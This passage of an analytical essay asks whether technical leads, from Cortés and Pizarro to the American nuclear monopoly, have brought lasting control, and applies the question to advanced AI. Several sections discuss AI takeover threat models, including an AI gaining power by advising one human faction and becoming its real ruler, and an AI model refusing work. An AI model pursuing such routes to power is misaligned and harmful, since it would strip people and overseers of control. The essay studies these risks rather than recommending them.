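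They based their prediction on a theory that Simonton had published in 1985. Let x be the number of standard deviations by which a leader's intelligence exceeds the group's average, and let Φ(x) be the share of the group who are less intelligent than the leader. The theory assumes that less intelligent people can follow the leader only if the gap is at most one standard deviation, and that more intelligent people may challenge the leader. Influence is the share who can follow minus the share who may challenge:

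[Φ(x) − Φ(x − 1)] − [1 − Φ(x)].

This is highest when x is 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2. For staff with an average IQ of 106, the best IQ for their leader would be about 124, which is close to what Antonakis and colleagues found.

However, intelligence explained only about 4% of the variation in ratings beyond what personality, age and sex explained. If the scores followed a normal curve, only about 40 of the 171 managers had an IQ above 120, so the evidence for the decline comes from few people. And the ratings measured colleagues' opinions of a manager, which may differ from what the manager achieved.

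*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* used much more data, from 48,558 people in Britain and the United States, and found no level of ability beyond which more stopped helping with education, work or health. Both results could be right, since someone colleagues find hard to follow may lose some influence at work and still do well in life.

Intelligence may also help people use an office more than it helps them win one. *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018) reports a study in which raters judged 39 American presidents from anonymous extracts of their biographies, using adjectives such as "curious", "inventive" and "wise". The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.56 with historians' ratings of presidential greatness. This may partly be hindsight, because biographers are more likely to call a president wise if things went well. As for winning office,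 Antonakis and colleagues note that the brightest presidents won by the narrowest margins.

### Restriction of range

Correlations among successful people can make ability look much less important than it is, a problem statisticians call restriction of range. People usually have to be fairly able to become presidents or chief executives. Those who do are more alike in ability than the general population, so other differences, such as luck and ambition, explain more of who does best among them.

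If the correlation between a test and performance is r in the whole population, then in a group selected by test score it becomes

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²),

where u is the standard deviation of scores in the group divided by that in the population. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, give an example that starts with a correlation of 0.50.

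| Share of people selected, from the top scores down | Correlation between test and performance |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 |
| Top 50% | 0.33 |
| Top 10% | 0.23 |
| Top 5% | 0.21 |

An extra point on the test predicts as much improvement in the top 5% as in everyone else. The correlation is lower within the top 5% only because their scores vary less.

Choosing people by their success, as studies of presidents do, also makes test scores look less predictive of performance than they are. In another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, keeping only the better half of performers lowers the correlation from 0.60 to 0.41 and makes an extra point on the test appear to predict less improvement than it really does.

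Selection can also make unrelated traits look opposed. If companies promote people on a mixture of intelligence and charm, a manager with little charm must be unusually intelligent to be promoted. As Sackett, Lievens and colleagues explain, this distorts the correlation between the two traits among those selected. Very intelligent managers may then seem less charming than other managers, even if the traits are unrelated in the population. This could partly explain the decline above IQ 120, although Antonakis and colleagues controlled for personality.

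Psychologists disagree about when to correct for restriction of range. Ones and Viswesvaran, in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, defend making this correction in studies that test people already in a job. Even a perfect correction would apply only to the range of human ability.

### Experts who stayed dependent

People who were far ahead of everyone around them in one field are a somewhat closer comparison with advanced AI. The useful questions in each case are what they gained, who controlled the other resources they needed to use their expertise, and what stopped them from turning their gains into more power.

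Richard Trevithick, the Cornish engineer whom Patel mentions, built compact engines that ran on high-pressure steam. In 1804 one of his locomotives pulled ten tons of iron and about 70 men along a Welsh tramway, but its weight broke the cast-iron rails. He needed stronger rails, which hardly anyone made yet, and the owners of mines and ironworks had the money he needed. He did not patent the efficient pumping engine he built in 1812, so the mine owners kept most of what it saved them. He then spent about ten years in South America, where war ruined his mining ventures. Parliament refused him a pension, and when he died in 1833 his workmates paid for the funeral.

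James Watt, who had improved the steam engine a generation earlier, died rich. His partner, Matthew Boulton, had a factory and political connections, and Parliament extended Watt's patent to 1800. Mine owners had to pay Watt and Boulton a third of the value of the coal the engines saved. The difference between Watt's wealth and Trevithick's therefore owed much more to capital and law than to engineering skill.

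Jesuit missionaries in seventeenth-century China gained high office through their expertise. The emperor claimed to rule with the approval of Heaven, so a calendar that got eclipses wrong was politically embarrassing. In 1644 the German Jesuit Johann Adam Schall von Bell predicted a solar eclipse more accurately than the court's Chinese and Muslim astronomers. Eclipse prediction was an ideal way for an expert to prove his skill, because anyone could watch the sky and see whose prediction was right. The new Qing dynasty put Schall in charge of its astronomical bureau.

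Twenty years later, a rival accused Schall of plotting against the state, and the regents who ruled for the young Kangxi emperor sentenced him to death. They spared him after an earthquake but executed five of his Chinese colleagues. When Kangxi took an interest in the dispute, he had the astronomers predict the length of a shadow at noon. Schall's successor, Ferdinand Verbiest, won and took over the bureau.

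The Jesuits' real aim was to convert China to Christianity. Kangxi officially tolerated their religion in 1692, but his successor banned it in 1724 and expelled most missionaries, though he let the astronomers stay in Beijing. Better astronomical predictions had made the Jesuits useful to the emperor, but he could keep using their skills without tolerating their religion.

The scientists who built the atomic bomb had far more powerful knowledge, but the American government owned nearly everything else the project needed. It spent about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, most of them at the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition against using the bomb unless the terms of surrender had been published and Japan had refused them. The petition did not reach President Truman before the attack on Hiroshima.

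The scientists also disagreed with one another. Robert Oppenheimer and three other leading physicists had advised the government that no demonstration of the bomb was likely to end the war. After the war, scientists successfully campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy. But when a committee under Oppenheimer opposed a rapid programme to build the hydrogen bomb, Truman went ahead with other physicists who were willing to work on it. In 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime project, affected the balance of power on his own by passing secrets to the Soviet Union, but he gained no power himself.

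Expertise made the owners of Medallion, a fund run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, extremely rich. The mathematician Jim Simons founded the firm and hired scientists to find patterns in market prices. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman estimates that from 1988 to 2018 the fund earned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after them. At 39% a year, $10 billion would grow to about $270 billion in 10 years and $7 trillion in 20.

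Nothing like that happened, because Medallion kept its size to roughly $10 billion and paid out its profits. A fund that buys a lot of one stock pushes up the price and so loses part of the gain it hoped to make. Suppose a small fund could earn 80% a year, but each extra billion dollars lowered the return by four percentage points. Its annual profit would peak at $4 billion, when it managed $10 billion. At $20 billion it would earn nothing. Medallion relied on other traders' mistakes, which were scarce. Better mathematics could find more of them, but not an unlimited number.

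Some of the money did buy political influence. Robert Mercer, who helped run the firm, was an important backer of Donald Trump in 2016, while Simons was one of the Democrats' largest donors. The firm also remained subject to the law, and in 2021 current and former executives agreed to pay up to $7 billion to settle a tax dispute.

### Experts who gained lasting control

Larry Page and Sergey Brin also started with a technical lead. As graduate students at Stanford in the late 1990s, they found that ranking web pages by the links pointing to them produced much better search results. They too needed other people's resources, but no single owner could stop them. They could copy web pages without paying for them, they ran their program on cheap, ordinary computers, and investors competed to fund them.

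When Google sold shares to the public in 2004, the founders kept shares with ten votes each. More than 20 years later, they still had a majority of the votes in its parent company, although they owned a much smaller part of its stock. Meanwhile, users' clicks helped to improve the search results and advertising paid for data centres, so Google now owns more AI computing power than any other company. But the founders control only a company, which a government can still restrain. In 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly on search.

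The Medici family turned success in banking into control of a state. Giovanni de' Medici founded the family's bank in 1397, and it became the pope's main banker. Expertise had also made two earlier Florentine banking companies, the Bardi and the Peruzzi, rich. They collapsed in the 1340s, partly because they had lent heavily to King Edward III of England and could not force a king with an army to repay them.

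Giovanni's son Cosimo used the bank's money to build a political following in Florence. His rivals exiled him in 1433, but his supporters brought him back a year later. The city chose many of its officials by drawing names from bags, and Cosimo's allies controlled which names went in. The bank collapsed in 1494, but by then the family's power no longer depended on its skill at banking, and it dominated Florence for most of the three centuries after Cosimo's return.

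Unlike Schall or Oppenheimer, Cosimo gained a say over who held the offices that could have stopped him. Page and Brin did something similar inside their company by keeping the votes that elect its directors. This suggests that how much lasting power experts get from a lead depends less on the size of the lead than on whether they can use it to gain control of appointments, votes or force. However, these are famous cases rather than a random sample, so they cannot show how often experts succeed.

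### What does not carry over to AI

People cannot be copied or sped up. Trevithick could not build engines in Cornwall, run mines in Peru and lobby Parliament all at once, but copies of an AI system could do several such jobs at the same time. Copying would not have removed every limit, though. A thousand copies of Simons would have competed to profit from the same mistakes by other traders, and a thousand copies of Oppenheimer would still have needed the government's uranium.

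Copying can also weaken an expert's bargaining position. The emperor had a reason to keep Verbiest content because he had few other astronomers as good. If an AI model refused to work, its owner could retrain it or run an earlier version, as long as the owner still controlled the computers. The owner would then hold the power that an expert gets from being hard to replace.

That would change if the owner could no longer manage without the system. The Qing emperor could expel most of the missionaries because other people collected his taxes and commanded his troops.

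## What technical leads have done for humans and for states

People who expect a superintelligent system to take control often compare humans with chimpanzees. Humans are substantially smarter, and they decide what happens to chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a short essay that questions the comparison, notes that Yudkowsky used it to answer Chollet in 2017. The comparison's relevance to AI depends on where human power came from, and researchers disagree about that.

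### Clever individuals or accumulated knowledge?

In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker notes that almost everything an animal eats has evolved defences, such as speed or armour in prey and poisons in plants. Predators evolve ways round these defences, but both sides change only over many generations. A human can think of a trap in an afternoon, and the prey can still respond only by evolving. Pinker describes Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon smoking an armadillo out of its burrow. When they dug in the wrong places, one of them pushed a knotted vine down the hole and twirled it so that the others could hear where to dig. Prehistoric humans probably drove many large animals to extinction soon after reaching a new region.

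Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. Sir John Franklin's British expedition got stuck in the ice at King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in 1846. It had a large library and three years' food, but everyone died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, he learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sleds, and his crew survived. Franklin also had about 130 people to feed, while the Inuit lived in small groups, so ignorance may not have been the only cause of the deaths.

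Boyd and colleagues' better example is the Polar Inuit of Greenland. An epidemic in the 1820s killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered these tools and badly needed them, but could not reinvent them in 40 years. They started using them again only when other Inuit arrived and showed them how.

Relying on one's own reasoning can even be dangerous. *The human life history*, a later paper on the same theory, gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People make it edible by soaking and toasting it for a long time. A clever cook who tasted the root halfway through might decide the remaining steps were pointless, because the small amounts of cyanide left have no taste. But eating those amounts over many years does serious harm.

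The two sides agree more than they seem to. Pinker includes language and cooperation in his explanation, and Boyd and colleagues think the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and reasoning about causes. They disagree about how much of human success such abilities explain.

The fossils seem to favour culture over brain size, though brain shape may also have mattered. *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, a study of 20 fossil skulls, found that brains were already within today's range of sizes 300,000 years ago. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, so people with brains of modern size spent about 96% of that time without it. But the brain's shape kept changing, and only skulls less than 35,000 years old have the same round shape as ours, according to *The evolution of modern human brain organization*. Jean-Jacques Hublin, who worked on the research,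 says in Neuroscience News' *Modern Human Brain Organization Emerged Only Recently* that this change seems to parallel the gradual appearance of modern behaviour. Even so, more than 20,000 years passed between the modern shape and the first farms, and better brains can hardly explain why people can do so much more today than in 1800.

### What each explanation implies for AI

If Pinker is right, AI could be dangerous because of its speed. A system that devised new attacks within hours would face laws and armies that take months or years to adapt, much as human hunters faced prey that could adapt only by evolving. But people are better placed than mammoths were, because they can understand what is happening, change their defences within their own lifetimes and use other AI systems to help.

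If culture explains human power, a single brilliant system may add little. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, because he benefits from what other people discovered and built. By the same reasoning, a system twice as intelligent as any person would not have technology twice as good, because each person adds almost nothing to the knowledge and technology people share. Even John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, could not finish the work on the atomic bomb almost immediately when he joined it.

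This is less reassuring than it sounds, because AI systems learn from a large part of what people have written down. AI Impacts guesses that they will be better than people at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating. They can also pass on skills much faster, since a copy of an AI model has all the skills of the original as soon as it starts running. Men in hunter-gatherer societies, according to figures that Pinker cites, produce less food than they eat until they are 18, and produce the most at 32. If accumulated knowledge is the source of power, this supports the reply to Patel that one AI system is already a collective.

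But power also requires authority, as Patel argued, and AI Impacts notes that people may choose not to grant AI systems much of it. An AI system would also join a society that already accumulates knowledge quickly, so it could not repeat our ancestors' jump from accumulating almost nothing to accumulating a great deal.

The two explanations may also depend on each other. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* presents models in which learning from others takes hold only at intermediate levels of ability, because the least able have nothing worth copying and the most able don't need to copy. If this holds outside the models, human culture needed fairly clever individuals to get started, and a sufficiently capable AI system might need less help from others than we do.

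Whichever explanation is right, other animals could not copy what humans had. States and companies can copy a rival's technology by taking it apart or hiring engineers who understand it. Contests between human groups are therefore probably a better guide to what a lead in AI would bring than the human lead over other animals.

### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that a small force with a modest lead can sometimes conquer a large part of the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in Tenochtitlan, a capital of more than 200,000 people, and ruled through him. After a revolt drove the Spaniards out in 1520, they came back and conquered the city the next year.

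Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. The emperor, Atahualpa, had about 40,000 men nearby and felt he had little to fear, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. Pizarro ambushed him at their first meeting, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean trade. Portugal kept most of them for about a century, until Dutch and English fleets arrived.

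The Spaniards had an advantage from steel, horses and gunpowder, but they could still be killed. Afonso's technical lead was even smaller, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this kind of thing before. The Portuguese had spent a century capturing ports around Africa.

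He wrote the essay after reading Wikipedia, then tested his views by making predictions before reading a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history. *predictions questions about conquistadors* reports that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. He now ranks horses as the most useful technology and handguns as fairly unimportant. Cortés also had a shipbuilder, whose small fleet on the lake around Tenochtitlan may have been necessary for victory.

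The archaeologist David Carballo puts much more weight on local allies. In Oxford University Press's *Native conquistadors* (2021), he calls it a myth that a few hundred Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire. The people of Tlaxcala, who had resisted the empire for decades, fought Cortés before joining him. They gave him food, shelter, knowledge of the country and tens of thousands of experienced warriors. By Kokotajlo's figures, the final assault on Tenochtitlan involved about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies, so the Spaniards were roughly 1% of the army.

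The allies misjudged what they would get. Carballo explains that a victorious Mexican state normally taxed the losers and left their politics and religion alone, while Spain wanted to rule directly. Tlaxcala kept some self-government, and *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* mentions that its people gained privileges such as the right to bear arms. But the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of the whole region.

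Disease also helped them. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says that smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlan and helped Cortés take the city as much as weapons and strategy did. Kokotajlo replies that Cortés had effectively ruled Mexico for several months before the disease arrived, that it killed his allies too, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. He thinks Cortés had at least a 10% chance of succeeding without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%. At the low end of that range, Cortés would probably have failed without the disease.

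A death toll alone doesn't show how much an army has been weakened. An army that outnumbers its enemy by 1,000 to one still has an advantage of 100 to one after losing nine-tenths of its soldiers, but it may lose far more than nine-tenths of its strength if the dead include most of its commanders. Disease probably helped the Spaniards even more in keeping control than in the conquest itself. *Pandemic Spikes and Broken Spears* (Diaz-Cayeros, Espinosa-Balbuena and Jha, 2022) describes the fall in the native population after the conquest as catastrophic, and such a fall must have made it harder to drive the Spaniards out.

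Kokotajlo draws the lesson that an AI system could take power without an army of robots, by advising one human faction in a conflict with another and ending up as the real ruler of the winning side. The role of Tlaxcala supports this, because a faction that badly wants to defeat an old enemy may not look closely at what its new ally wants. The comparison is weaker on experience. Pizarro knew how such conquests worked and the Incas did not, but modern governments have long experience of coups and spies, and an AI system would be making its first attempt. Kokotajlo accepts this but thinks greater intelligence might make up for it.

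### Industrial Britain

Davidson's Forethought essay cites an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, the share rose from roughly 1% in 1500 to 9% in 1900, and Britain never came close to producing half of world output. The share had already reached about 3% by 1700, before steam-powered factories existed, so the industrial revolution accounts for a threefold rise at most.

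Britain tried to stop other countries from copying its machines. Skilled workers could not legally emigrate until 1824, and Parliament restricted exports of machinery until 1843. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned how to build and run the best cotton-spinning machines, left for the United States and soon had them working in Rhode Island. Britain's lead lasted about a century. The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s, and Germany's did so shortly before the First World War.

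By the early twentieth century, Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's people. Industry helped, but some of the most important conquests came before industrialization and depended on local allies. The East India Company won control of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey in 1757 after Mir Jafar, a commander on the other side, agreed to betray his ruler. In its war with China from 1839 to 1842, Britain had steam-powered gunboats and won easily. It gained Hong Kong and trading rights but did not rule China. It also never had general control over France, Germany or the United States.

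In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the rise of leading economies has depended mainly on how widely they adopted new technology, and less on whether they invented it or dominated the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts through many more industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But American firms then put computers to use more widely than Japanese firms did. Ding attributes such differences largely to how many ordinary engineers a country trains, which can matter more than having the best scientists.

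If Ding is right, a country with the best AI model could gain less than one whose factories and hospitals make better use of a slightly worse model. But adoption might happen much faster this time. It used to take decades partly because people had to learn new skills, and an AI system that can do an engineer's work already has those skills. Ding's argument is also about how countries become the leading economy, whereas a group that used AI to break into military networks or stage a coup would not need the rest of the country to adopt anything.

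### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It also had by far the largest economy in the world, and the war had hardly damaged its factories. Yet in those four years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

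One reason is that the United States had few bombs. It had nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in 1948, with too few aircraft and trained crews to deliver them reliably. The Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. Nuclear weapons also can't be used to collect taxes or police a city, so even a successful attack would have left the United States with a vast country to occupy.

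American leaders didn't know how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In the summer of 1949, their intelligence service thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one within weeks. Espionage had helped them, and their first bomb closely followed an American design.

It is hard to know how much more the United States could have gained from its nuclear monopoly if it had tried. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and others suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons, but President Truman never issued such an ultimatum. If the monopoly brought little control mainly because bombs were scarce and hard to deliver, that is reassuring about other short leads. But if Truman's restraint was the main reason, we can learn little from the case about what a more ruthless leader, or an AI system, would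 do with a similar advantage.

### Leads that produced little

To find out how often a technical lead brings control, one has to count all the groups that had a lead, including those that never gained control. Suppose 100 groups had a large technical lead over their neighbours and five of them conquered an empire. A historian who studied only those five would find that every conqueror had a lead, and might conclude that a lead is usually enough, although it was enough for only five groups in 100.

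Kokotajlo denies choosing his cases this way. He points out that three conquerors from one small region succeeded within a few decades, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas, so the Spaniards had few other chances to fail against an empire of that size. But a reader who replied to *predictions questions about conquistadors* listed several places where Europeans did badly around the same time. The Spaniards had much less success against the Maya, who were divided among many small states. The Portuguese achieved nothing of note in Japan and even less in China, and in India they remained one minor power among many.

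Hernando de Soto is perhaps the best comparison, because he had fought alongside Pizarro in Peru. In 1539 he landed in Florida with more than 600 men and about 200 horses, a much larger force than either Pizarro or Cortés started with. He had the same weapons and experience, and he also took local rulers hostage. But each ruler controlled only a small part of the region, so capturing one gave him little power over the next. The expedition conquered no territory. De Soto died during it, and about half of his men reached Mexico after four years.

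A technical lead doesn't guarantee control, even when the technology stays secret. The Byzantine Empire had Greek fire, a burning liquid that its sailors sprayed at enemy ships, and it guarded the recipe so well that nobody knows it today. The weapon helped save Constantinople from Arab fleets, but the empire never won back Egypt. In China, the Song dynasty led the world in gunpowder, printing and navigation. It lost the north to invaders in 1127, and the Mongols conquered the rest by 1279, partly by using Chinese engineers and weapons.

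| Case | Size of lead | Resources at the start | Local allies | Years until rivals caught up | Control gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and other animals | Very large | Small groups with simple tools | Hardly any | Never | Most land and most large animals |
| Cortés in Mexico | Large in weapons and horses | About 500 men | Tens of thousands of warriors | Conquered first | The Aztec empire |
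| Pizarro in Peru | Large in weapons and horses | 168 men | Some Inca generals and their troops | Conquered first | The Inca empire, fully after 40 years |
| Afonso in the Indian Ocean | Small, mainly in ships and cannons | About 1,000 men | Some local rulers | About 100 | Ports and much of the trade |
| De Soto in North America | Large in weapons and horses | More than 600 men | Few that lasted | Did not catch up during the expedition | None |
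| Industrial Britain | Large | About 3% of world output in 1700 | Many, especially in India | About 100 | A large empire, but not the other great powers |
| American nuclear monopoly | Very large in one weapon | The world's largest economy | Western Europe and others | 4 | Little over the Soviet Union |

### When a lead became control

A technical lead usually gave control only if the leader could use it before the other side learned to copy or resist it. Cortés needed two years to defeat the Aztecs, who learned quickly, but mostly by losing battles. They never mastered the long pikes that Kokotajlo thinks would have done most to stop the Spanish horsemen. The Incas had more time. A few years after Atahualpa's death, Manco Inca's rebels wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but still couldn't retake the capital. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, but it would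 have needed many more bombs and aircraft to dominate a country as large as the Soviet Union.

Small groups of conquerors also needed people on the other side to work for them. Cortés had help from Tlaxcala, Pizarro from Inca generals, and the East India Company from Mir Jafar. In each case, the newcomers found an existing conflict and offered one side a way to win it. Humans needed no such help against other animals, perhaps because their lead was so much larger and lasted so long.

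Conquest was easier when the other side already obeyed a single ruler. Cortés and Pizarro each gave orders to an empire through a captive emperor. The Maya had no emperor to capture, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697. A country with one well-organised government may therefore be better at defending its borders but easier to take over by gaining control of its leaders.

The size of a technical lead explains less about what its holder gains than one might expect. Afonso de Albuquerque had a small lead and gained control of trade in the Indian Ocean. De Soto had the same advantages in North America that Pizarro had when he conquered the Inca Empire, but he gained nothing there. The United States had the atomic bomb before the Soviet Union did, but could not make it leave Eastern Europe.
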